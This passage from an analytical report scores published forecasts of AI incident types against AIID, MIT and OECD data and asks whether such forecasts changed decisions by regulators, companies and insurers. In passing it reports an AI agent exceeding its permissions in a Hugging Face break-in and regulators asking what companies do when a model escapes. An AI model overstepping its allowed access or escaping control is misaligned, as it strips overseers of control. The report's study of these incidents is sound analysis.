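All four have since occurred. Fraud is now among the most common kinds of incident in the database. OpenAI has reported several covert propaganda campaigns that used its models, and in February 2025 it banned accounts that had apparently used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Other anticipated risks, such as growing inequality and damage to the livelihoods of artists and writers,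 are harder to check. AI may already be contributing to both, but no single event would confirm it.

Weidinger and colleagues' forecast was much more specific than Yampolskiy's rule and predated ChatGPT, but it included no probabilities or dates. A reader in 2022 could not have learned from their list that fraud would become common while recorded cyberattacks remained rare.

Weidinger's list covered only language models, so it left out cloned voices and fake videos, which have since become common. Neither that list nor Yampolskiy's eight predictions had a separate entry for an agent that exceeds its permissions, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Both lists reflected the systems Weidinger and Yampolskiy had in mind, and later systems did other things and failed in other ways.

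*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on Hugging Face. It extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risks and compared them with the risks in MIT's repository of research and with incidents in the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, while researchers focused more on effects on society. Both groups gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common among the incidents.

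Even if press coverage inflates the share of fraud in the database, developers and researchers said little about fraud, which was already well documented when the study appeared. A developer could have filled this gap without special foresight by checking the list against recorded incidents before adding risks that nobody had yet seen.

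## How well published forecasts have scored

Weidinger's list gives no probabilities, so a reader can check only whether each risk came true. Probabilities allow a finer test because they show how strongly the forecaster expected one kind of incident over another. Few published forecasts of AI incidents include them. The most detailed forecast that does came fairly close to the total number of incidents in 2025, but it predicted the mix of kinds less accurately than copying the 2024 mix would have.

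### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the kind of incident that occurred. If a forecaster gives misuse 40% and privacy breaches 5%, a case of misuse scores ln 0.4 = −0.92 and a privacy breach scores ln 0.05 = −3.00. The forecaster's overall score is the average over many incidents, and closer to zero is better. If the forecaster gave a probability of zero to a kind of incident that occurs even once, the average is minus infinity, which is another reason for smoothing.

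Forecasters get the highest expected logarithmic score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the next incident has a 60% chance of being misuse. Their expected score is −0.67 if they report 60% and −0.98 if they exaggerate to 90%. If the score were simply the probability given to the right answer, exaggerating would raise their expected score from 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

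If p_k is the actual share of kind k and q_k the forecast, the average score is Σ p_k ln q_k, which is highest when the forecast equals the actual mix. The shortfall from that maximum is

loss = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k),

measured in nats per incident. A loss of 0.1 nats means that the forecast gave the kinds that occurred probabilities about 10% lower, on average, than a perfect forecast of the mix would have.

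A calibration check compares each stated probability with the frequency that followed, so it shows which kinds of incident the forecaster got wrong. But one perfectly calibrated forecast can be more useful than another. Suppose half of all incidents happen in banks, where 50% are misuse, and half in hospitals, where 10% are. A forecaster who always gives misuse a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gives it 50% in banks and 10% in hospitals. The second forecast is more useful and has the better logarithmic score, −0.51 against −0.61.

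### A hindcast for 2024

The simplest forecast of the mix of incident kinds is the previous year's mix. The table applies the 2023 shares to the 215 incidents that AIID recorded for 2024.

| Domain | Forecast share | Expected incidents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 12.8% | 27 | 26 |
| Privacy and security | 9.4% | 20 | 12 |
| Misinformation | 20.8% | 45 | 40 |
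| Malicious actors and misuse | 26.2% | 56 | 83 |
| Human-computer interaction | 4.7% | 10 | 10 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 3.4% | 7 | 4 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 22.8% | 49 | 40 |

Copying the previous year's mix of incidents as the forecast loses 0.044 nats per incident relative to the true mix, while an even spread over the seven domains loses 0.32. Copying therefore eliminates about 86% of the even spread's loss. Misuse accounts for 0.037 of the remaining 0.044 nats.

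If the true probability of misuse had been 26.2%, the count would typically have varied by about 6 in either direction by chance, but the actual error was 27. The 26.2% was an estimate from only 149 incidents, and allowing for that uncertainty, the error is about 2.5 times its typical size, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. A forecast given as a range would have looked better than the single figure.

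Even so, the hindcast is weaker evidence of change than it seems. Two samples of n₁ and n₂ incidents from the same mix of seven kinds differ by chance, and the average loss this causes is about

(7 − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

For 149 and 215 incidents that is 0.034 nats, about three quarters of the loss observed. The two years do not differ significantly in a standard test across all seven domains (p = 0.26). Misuse stands out when considered alone, but nobody had singled it out beforehand. The hindcast also overstates how well a forecaster would have done, because the 2023 counts include incidents that editors added later.

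### The mix in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the change was too large to be due to chance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies 57% of that year's incidents as misuse, up from 39%. The initiative labels intent separately from domain, and the share of incidents labeled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

A full breakdown by year is harder to find, but subtracting an older set of totals from a newer one gives a rough substitute. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) lists the domains of all 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker on 10 June 2026. The AI Incident Database has an older, undated breakdown of 988 incidents by domain. Of the 510 incidents that make up the difference, 284 (56%) are misuse, 87 misinformation, 53 system failures, 36 privacy and security, and 24 discrimination and toxicity. The remaining 26 belong to the two smallest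 domains, which can't be separated because the older page omits them.

| Forecast for the 510 newer incidents | Share of misuse | Loss per incident (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 mix, with the growth of misuse continued | 53% | 0.03 |
| 2024 mix | 39% | 0.09 |
| 2023 mix | 26% | 0.21 |
| Even spread | 14% | 0.56 |

The mix of incident kinds goes out of date quickly. The 2023 mix lost 0.04 nats per incident on 2024 incidents and about five times as much on newer ones. The best forecast in the table assumes misuse kept outgrowing the other kinds as fast as it had from 2023 to 2024.

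That trend would have forecast 2025 well, but it seems to have failed soon afterwards. Another year of it would have raised misuse from 57% of incidents in 2025 to about 70% in 2026. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative calculated the 57%, its tracker held 426 cases of misuse, or 35% of the total, which implies about 1,217 incidents. By June 2026 it held 567 cases of misuse among 1,498 incidents, so misuse made up about half of the incidents added in between.

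These comparisons are imperfect because some of the newer entries describe old events, and the labels on older entries may have changed between the two counts. The misinformation figures suggest that labels did change. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that misinformation fell in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 87 additional cases. The ranking of the forecasts doesn't depend on these labels, though. If forecasts are scored only on the share of incidents that are misuse, taking 57% as the correct share for 2025, the 2024 mix still clearly beats the 2023 mix.

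### The AI Incident Forecasting project

AI Incident Forecasting, published in November 2025, predicts the number of AIID incidents up to 2030, in total and for each of the seven domains. It won a hackathon run by the AI safety organisations Apart Research and BlueDot Impact.

It uses two models. The first, a Poisson regression, fits a growth curve with a bend in 2021 to the yearly totals, giving more weight to recent years. The second estimates each domain's share of the total, giving extra weight to domains that have recently surged. The team then ran many simulations with random variations to get a median forecast and a 90% interval, which should contain the true number nine times out of ten.

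To test the method, the team forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier years.

| Year | Recorded | Model | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | About 3 away |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The model was off by an average of 15.7 incidents a year, compared with 26.4 for the baseline. But the baseline was closer in two of the three years, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The baseline takes the average of the previous three years and scales it up by recent growth, so its forecasts are much too low when growth speeds up. Applying the previous year's growth rate would have given 149 × 149/98 = 227 for 2024, an error of 12, compared with 11 for the model.

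The team reports a test of only the totals, not the shares, so the part of the project that forecasts kinds of incident had no track record.

The claim that the intervals are well calibrated rests on the same three years. The team adjusted an uncertainty setting until the intervals contained all three totals. With the setting near 0.60, the intervals missed the 2023 total, and at 0.686 they contained all three. Because the 0.686 setting was chosen to fit those years, the fit doesn't show that the intervals will contain future totals. Even without the adjustment, three years would prove little, since a method whose intervals contain the true total only 60% of the time would succeed in all three years with a probability of 0.6³, or 22%. That probability falls below 5% only after six successes in a row.

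The intervals in the test were also wide, averaging 1.68 times the number they surrounded, if "relative width" has its usual meaning. The interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents around a median of 1,902, so its relative width is only 0.66. The forecast for five years ahead is therefore much more certain than the forecasts for the following year, although it should be less certain.

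The project's headline was that incidents would increase 6- to 11-fold by 2030. The team calculated this by dividing the ends of the interval by 215, which it gives as the number for 2025 but is the recorded total for 2024. Dividing by 302, its own median forecast for 2025, gives a 4- to 8-fold increase.

### Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 AIID incidents for 2025, and TechRound reported a Cybernews count of 346. The median forecast of 302 was 13% to 17% too low. That is a respectable error for such a fast-growing number, but the team made the forecast when most of the year was over and used the incidents already recorded. The model's forecasts for the three previous years, which were used as tests, were also too low.

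The forecasts for the separate domains were much worse.

| Domain | Recorded for 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Evidence on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 83 | 76 | About 200 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | Fewer than in 2024 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 40 | 42 | No yearly count available |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 26 | 37 | Fewer than in 2024 |
| Privacy and security | 12 | 30 | No yearly count available |
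| Human-computer interaction | 10 | 30 | More than in 2024, but probably at most 25 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 4 | 20 | At most 3 |

The figure for misuse is 57% of the two totals for the year. The directions for misinformation, discrimination and human-computer interaction come from Booth, who wrote in January 2026, so incidents added since then may have changed them. The limit of 3 for the last domain comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which reports no more than 3 incidents in any year. Its labels must differ somewhat from those in the project's data, which have 5 incidents for 2023.

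The project expected misuse to fall from 39% of incidents to 25%, but it rose to 57%. Its forecast mix for 2025 has a loss of 0.24 nats per incident on the 510 newer incidents, compared with 0.09 for the unchanged 2024 mix. When incidents are classified only as misuse or not, with an observed misuse share of 57%, the losses are 0.22 and 0.07.

The likely cause is that the team blended the model's shares with the long-run historical mix and with an even split between the domains. Like smoothing, this keeps a forecast from overreacting to a few incidents, but here it seems to have been far too strong. It would explain why the forecast had the smallest domain growing from 4 incidents to 20 while the largest shrank. The forecast decline also conflicts with the team's description of the method, which includes a rule to stop domains from declining. The project's summary still lists misuse among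 the domains with the largest increases, because the forecast has it growing rapidly after 2025, to 691 incidents in 2030.

For 2026 the median forecast is 438 incidents, including 118 cases of misuse. It is too early to score the total. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, and later roundups counted 109 for the next three months and 148 for May to July. Many of these entries describe events from earlier years. Of the 122 entries numbered 1471 to 1592 in Atherton's August roundup, 72 describe events from 2026 and 37 describe events from 2025. If that proportion holds for all 148 entries from May to July, editors were adding about 29 incidents from 2026 per month, or 350 a year, and they will add more after the year ends. A final total of 438 is therefore quite possible. The misuse forecast looks too low again, because it is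 27% of the forecast total and the actual share is probably around half.

### Projections from the OECD's monitor

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, projected the number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor. The monthly count averaged about 20 in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The team extended the series from October 2024 to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight than older ones, and described three scenarios:

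- more than 2,500 a month by 2030, if AI spreads unchecked
- about 1,000 a month, if regulation slows the growth
- a decline after 2025, possibly to below the level of 2024, under strong regulation

The projection can't be given a logarithmic score because the team attached no probabilities to its three scenarios. Almost any number in 2030 will be close to one of them or lie between two, so the projection can hardly turn out to be wrong, as it could have if the team had given the first scenario 70%.

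Whether the count is following the highest scenario depends on whether it includes hazards. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326, and Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar average of about 330 a month for 2025. These numbers are well below the 844 of early 2024, but Stanford HAI's cover only incidents, and the projection also includes hazards.

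The monitor's running total includes both. According to the OECD, it stood at about 17,048 when the newest events were from mid-September 2026 and had reached about 18,935 in November, an increase of roughly 1,000 a month. This pace fits the highest scenario, in which steady growth from 500 a month in late 2023 to 2,500 in 2030 would also pass about 1,000 in late 2026. But two months is a short period, and the monitor may have added older events or widened its coverage during that time.

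Cebrian and colleagues also forecast the kinds of incident, grouping events by the principle of responsible AI that each one involves. They expected the sharpest rise in robustness and digital security, possibly to more than 1,000 cases a month by 2030, and only moderate growth in privacy and human rights. In AIID, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell from 2021 to 2025, which is evidence against the forecast for robustness. But the OECD's category also covers security, so the forecast could still prove right if attacks on AI systems increase.

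### Warnings in company filings

Warnings that companies give investors about AI are a kind of forecast. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must list the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these warnings with 1,901 incidents. For each incident, it identifies the companies that supplied or used the AI system and checks whether their filings had already named that type of risk, as classified by MIT's 24 risk subdomains.

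The companies had named the type beforehand in 45% of cases. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and its parent company Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no comparable risk in its filings before or afterwards. Overall, the filings cover 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to things like the information ecosystem or democratic processes.

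The low score is partly due to the narrow categories. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company did not name before the incident or in its next filing. This share falls to 42% with the seven broad domains, and is still 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match.

These figures count hits but not false alarms, so a company that warned of all 24 types every year would get a perfect result without having predicted anything. Companies are moving towards such blanket warnings. The share of S&P 500 firms that name AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and almost half of the valid matches already depend on a general sentence about the company's AI. A low hit rate doesn't prove poor foresight either, because a company may expect a harm to outsiders and reasonably conclude that it won't cost investors anything.

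### The missing record of resolved questions

Forecasting platforms could provide better evidence. Metaculus scores people's probabilities for future events once the outcomes are known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compares experts' predictions with those of practised forecasters. Neither appears to have published scores for a set of resolved questions about kinds of AI incident. MIT's Delphi study gives probabilities for 24 kinds of harm, but its forecast period runs until 2030.

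Such questions would need careful wording because the counts and labels for past incidents can change. AIID's total for 2024 was 215 in the hackathon project's data and 233 in Stanford HAI's, and the total for 2025 has probably grown since the count of 362. MIT plans to reclassify every incident in its tracker with a newer language model and revised instructions, which could change the share of misuse even if no incidents are added. A question about the mix of incidents should therefore specify the database, the date of the copy and the version of the labels.

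### Testing the mix and testing disasters

A forecast of the mix of incident types can be shown wrong quickly, because every recorded incident tests it. Suppose one forecaster predicts that 26% of incidents will be misuse, another predicts 39%, and the second is right. Each incident then favours the second forecaster by 0.037 nats on average. It takes about 80 incidents for the evidence to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1, which is less than three months at AIID's 2025 pace.

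Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 5% chance of happening in any given year, another gives it 10%, and 5% is right. A year without a catastrophe is only slightly more likely under the lower figure, 95% against 90%, so it would take about 180 years on average for the evidence to favor 5% by 20 to 1. Asking about many catastrophes at once would shorten the wait if they were independent, but the kinds that worry experts overlap. Good forecasts of the mix of incidents don't show that a forecaster is right about catastrophes, because someone can be very accurate about the share of fraud and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the risk of an attack on a power grid.

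Testing a forecast of the mix also takes longer than it seems when incidents come in clusters. If incidents always occurred in groups of five of the same kind, the 215 incidents of 2024 would provide only as much evidence as 43 independent ones. The uncertainty in a forecast share of 26% would then rise from 3 percentage points to 6.7. The jump to 39%, a difference of 13 points, would be less than twice the uncertainty instead of about four times.

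AIID's editors can create clusters too. In the May roundup, Atherton sorted the 109 entries from February to April 2026 into 11 themes, and the 148 entries from the next three months have nearly the same themes. With the two themes on AI agents and cybersecurity merged and the closest remaining pair matched, the earlier mix loses 0.044 nats per incident as a forecast of the later one, while an even spread loses 0.106. The loss of 0.044 is lower than expected, since chance alone would typically produce a loss of about 0.07 in samples this small.

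But 14 of the 25 later entries on political manipulation are about Kosovo. Atherton says he searched the local press and worked backwards after seeing reports of fake media around an election there, and he warns against using such clusters to measure how often harms occur. Counting the 14 as a single outbreak lowers the share of political manipulation from 17% to 9% and raises the forecast's loss to 0.062. One editor's decision about where to search therefore changed the score by about 40%.

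A forecaster can reduce this problem by scoring outbreaks instead of incidents, or by measuring how much the mix normally varies between batches and using that as the margin of error. Both methods leave fewer independent observations. With a few batches a year, it could take several years to tell a well-calibrated forecast of the mix from a lucky one.

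## Whether forecasts of this sort have changed decisions

A forecast of the kinds of AI incident can be accurate without changing what anyone does. To show that it changed a decision, a report must name the decision, establish that the forecast came first, and give a reason to think the choice would otherwise have been different. Suppose a bank plans to spend its fraud budget on better checks of identity papers, then reads a forecast that cloned voices will account for most AI fraud and decides to call customers back before large transfers instead. If the minutes record the original plan, there is reason to think the bank would have kept to it without the forecast.

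People rarely write down what they would have done without a forecast, so evidence that it changed their decision is usually missing. The effect is easier to establish if a company has committed in advance to a rule, such as adding a safeguard when a test gives a certain result, or if researchers show a forecast to some people and not to others.

Pre-release tests have changed at least one important decision about an AI model. Nobody appears to have documented a comparable case for forecasts based on counts of past incidents.

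### When a better forecast would matter

Someone with a limited budget should fund the safeguard that prevents the most harm for its cost:

value = share of incidents × loss per incident × fraction prevented / cost

The table compares two safeguards that cost the same. (All the figures are invented.)

| Kind of incident | Share | Loss per incident | Fraction prevented | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
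| A | 40% | 1 | 30% | 0.12 |
| B | 10% | 5 | 50% | 0.25 |

The safeguard against B is the better choice, although A is four times as common. If nothing about B changes, A's share would have to exceed 0.25/0.30, or 83%, to reverse the decision. If A instead grows at the expense of all other kinds equally, B's share shrinks too, and the decision reverses at 58%. In both cases, the safeguard against B remains the better choice whether A's forecast share is 30% or 50%.

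Errors in the estimated loss matter more here. B is the better choice only if its loss per incident is above 2.4, and an estimate of 5 could easily be twice the true figure. Forecasters can base shares on hundreds of recorded incidents, but they often have to guess the loss from a rare and severe one.

A precise forecast of the mix is useful when two options are nearly equal. If B's loss were 2.5, its safeguard would be worth 0.125, and A's safeguard would overtake it at a share of 42%. Misuse rose from 39% of AIID's incidents in 2024 to 57% in 2025. If A's share also rose from 39% to 57%, its safeguard would be worth 0.171, and someone who relied on the 39% figure would lose 0.046 per incident by funding B's safeguard instead. At a share of 43%, the loss would be only 0.004, so a forecast that is off by a point or two does little damage even close to the threshold.

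### Regulators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is probably the official document that comes closest to asking for such forecasts. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed the chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, tells companies to gather information about each risk from beyond their own model. Its eight suggested methods include analysing incident databases and forecasting general trends, but its examples of trends are things like computing power and energy use, rather than kinds of incident. Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, though a label such as "moderate" is enough. The only forecast it describes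 in detail is of when a company's models will reach the next level of risk, which concerns the timing of an ability.

Incident data have limited influence on which risks a company examines. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code names four by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies have to consider incidents and near misses when they look for other risks, so a forecast could add a risk to the list but not remove one of the four. Ordinary deepfake scams, however common, probably fall under none of the four. Leaving them out is defensible because the Code is about severe, large-scale harm.

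Under two provisions, evidence about incidents could change a company's decisions. Under the first, a company should reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses, including ones with similar models from other developers, suggest that its own risks are no longer acceptable. The Hugging Face break-in could therefore require OpenAI's competitors to reassess theirs. Under the second, companies must keep a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company should need a wider margin if its earlier estimates were wrong by a factor of ten than if they were wrong by a factor of two, but it can know how wrong they were only if it has scored them.

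The Code also commits companies to monitoring incident databases and reporting serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is harder to establish what regulators have done with the information. The European Commission says its AI Office has received information from companies and discussed it with them since 2025. The office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but it still prefers to begin with these "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Outsiders can't see whether the dialogues have changed any company's plans.

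One known use of the new powers followed the break-in at Hugging Face rather than a forecast. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of August. The Office asked how they test models for cybersecurity risks, what stops models from taking unsanctioned actions and what the companies do when a model escapes. It could have asked the same questions in June, but its powers had not yet taken effect and the break-in had not happened.

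The AI Office may also have lacked the staff to look ahead. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who had led the chapter's drafting warned that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a foresight unit with strong technical staff.

A recent change to the AI Act targets a specific kind of incident. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Such images were already a clear pattern in AIID. In his roundup of February 2026, Atherton pointed to seven cases involving minors at schools. But he also listed Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had reportedly generated and posted sexualised images of adults and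 minors. The public outcry over Grok could have led to the ban without any forecast.

The same package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. This will probably delay some of the incident reports that the AI Act was meant to produce.

In the United States, the debate is still about whether to collect the data. Neil Thompson of MIT told the National Institute of Standards and Technology that one open question was how to get better data to "understand and predict incident trends" (Thompson, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*). H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the types of incident and prepare for federal reporting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, is sceptical of sweeping requirements. He told Bloomberg Government that disclosure rules can fail to produce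 useful information and that a database should focus on critical incidents (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*).

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they have long collected security data and would meet less political resistance. This is probably the quickest way to get a working system. However, a government can't use a database of only security incidents to decide how much to spend on security compared with, say, medical errors.

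### Companies

The best-documented decision by an AI company is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy already required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Tests did not establish that Opus 4 had reached that level, but Anthropic could not rule it out as it had for earlier models, so it added filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. It released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without requiring these safeguards, so the assessment of Opus 4 was probably the reason for adding them.

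The assessment concerned a kind of misuse and gave neither a date nor a probability. It can't really be scored. If nobody makes a weapon with the model's help, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along.

Test results don't always change decisions. OpenAI's staff restarted their tests in July 2026 despite warnings, and they appear to have had no preset rule requiring them to stop.

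Decisions based on records of past incidents are harder to find, but companies' filings to investors are one place to look. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and linked 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

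| What the company disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general risk involving a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the general warnings were only loosely related to the incident. The company mentioned both the type of technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194.

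The seven incidents in the first two rows mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving company Cruise. The seven included none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content and none of the 57 errors by generative AI. Companies disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, which is too few to tell whether they disclose severe incidents more often.

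This doesn't show that companies ignored the other 300 incidents, because a company can fix a fault without mentioning it in a filing. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that this doesn't imply unlawful silence either.

The study also doesn't test whether incidents influenced the warnings, because Chincholikar and Chawla didn't check whether a company had added its general language before or after the incident. A better test would use incidents at other companies. If software firms began warning of invented court citations soon after a competitor was sued over them, while firms in unrelated businesses did not, the incident would be a likely reason for the new warnings.

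Overall trends can't show whether forecasts changed decisions. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. That rise could instead reflect the growth in incidents or AI use over those years, or companies copying one another's wording.

Companies also have a reason to hide how incidents influence them. McGregor notes that a written record of harm can end up as evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. If companies follow this advice, incident data could make their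 products safer without leaving any public evidence that it did.

### Insurers

Insurers should have more use than most for forecasts of the kinds of AI incident that will occur, because they set coverage and prices before any claims arrive. So far, several have sought to exclude AI risks rather than forecast them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that WR Berkley, Great American and AIG had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered practically any use of the technology. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

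None of these exclusions appears to rest on incident data. An insurer that excludes everything doesn't need to know whether fraud or medical errors will be more common. Its main worry is that one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once, because many customers use the same few models.

A forecast of the mix says nothing about that. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. The expected total is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the actual total will typically be within about $10 million of that. If they all stem from one shared model, there is a 99% chance of no losses and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The average number of incidents and the mix of kinds could be exactly the same in both cases, but only in the first could an ordinary insurer safely sell the policies. (These figures are invented.)

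Some insurers do set prices using forecasts, which they base on tests of the customer's own system. Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI models since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began selling similar policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both test a model's performance and estimate how likely it is to fall short of an agreed standard. This avoids much of the reference class problem, since the evidence comes from the same system in roughly the same use. The method works best for frequent, measurable errors. Testing a chatbot's accuracy reveals little about how likely someone is to use it for a crime.

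### Designers

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) concludes that AIID has fallen short of its original aim of helping companies avoid one another's mistakes, mainly because news reports rarely contain enough technical detail. AIID has also begun inviting companies to explain what went wrong, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have received a response.

A designer may not need technical detail to see that a product could cause a certain kind of harm. Farsight, a research tool that Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, reads the instructions someone is writing for an AI application and shows news reports of similar incidents from the AI Incident Database, along with possible uses and harms that a language model has suggested. The automatically chosen incidents serve as a small reference class.

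Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people who build prototypes with AI. Afterwards, the participants were better at identifying potential harms on their own and said the tool made them think more about the people who would use their product. The study did not measure what they later built, however, and it can't separate the effect of the real incidents from that of the language model's suggestions.

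Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, who also compiled the catalogue of risks from model cards, came closer to measuring a decision. Their tool, RiskRAG, combines model cards with about 600 real incidents to write a report on a model's risks in a particular use. In a study with 115 developers, designers and media professionals, RiskRAG led participants to choose between AI models more carefully. However, their choices had no consequences for them, and choosing more carefully doesn't necessarily mean choosing a safer model.

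Richards and colleagues also cite a 2023 classroom study in which undergraduates who worked with AIID gained a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency. All three studies suggest that seeing past incidents at the right moment affects what people think about. A stronger test would be to give such a tool to a random half of a company's product teams and compare the safeguards in the finished products a year later.

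### The headline about deepfake fraud

Atherton's roundup of 2 February 2026 included the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The trade publication Fraud Intelligence repeated the roundup's claim in *Deepfake-enabled fraud is now "default business model", finds AI incident logger* (2026).

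The post summarized new entries and did not estimate how common deepfake fraud was. Judging by their titles, about a quarter of the 108 entries concern scams that use AI to impersonate someone. Atherton called such scams the largest group in the batch, which is a reasonable description of the database. Calling the fraud "industrial scale" requires evidence about scams that are not in the database.

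Abraham and colleagues see the episode as a sign that the public wants such statements and that those who make them have a responsibility to get them right. McGregor, one of the paper's co-authors, later listed the Guardian article among AIID's achievements. Both views are reasonable, because the headline probably made more people aware of a real danger while giving them a false idea of the evidence for it.

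No decision has been traced to the headline. British regulators had an obvious decision to make, because the Online Safety Act provides for rules against fraudulent advertising that were not yet in force. In *Ultra realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams*, the consumer group Which? urged the regulator, Ofcom, to introduce these rules as soon as possible, citing a survey of 514 adults and an estimate that social media companies earned nearly £3.8 billion from scam advertisements in 2025. The revenue estimate is probably more useful to Ofcom than a count of incidents, because it shows who profits from the scams and who could stop them.

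### Platform rules and broad frameworks

If platforms can reduce deepfake harm and governments can't, even an accurate forecast will achieve little when only governments act on it. Abraham and colleagues report evidence of this difference between platforms and governments. After TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in August 2020, their measure of deepfake risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). Later and broader measures, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act, had no detectable effect or were followed by a rise in risk.

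The result for TikTok is much weaker than the p-value suggests. AIID recorded very few deepfake incidents at the time, so there was hardly anything to reduce. The measure of risk also adjusts for the popularity of deepfake software. If the software became more popular while recorded incidents stayed near zero, the measured risk would fall even if TikTok had done nothing.

The comparison is also unfair to the broad frameworks, because the Bletchley Declaration imposed no duties and most of the AI Act did not yet apply when the data ended in September 2025. Governments also tend to act when a problem is growing, so incidents may rise after a new law because they were already rising when it passed. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes, led to the greatest demand for new laws.

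TikTok announced its policy on deepfakes shortly before the 2020 US election, after Facebook and Twitter had adopted similar rules and while politicians and researchers were warning that deepfakes could mislead voters. There had been few deepfake incidents, so these warnings may well have influenced the platforms. But a slowed-down video that made the politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk had already caused a scandal in 2019, and that scandal alone may have prompted the new rules.

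### How accident categories guided aviation safety

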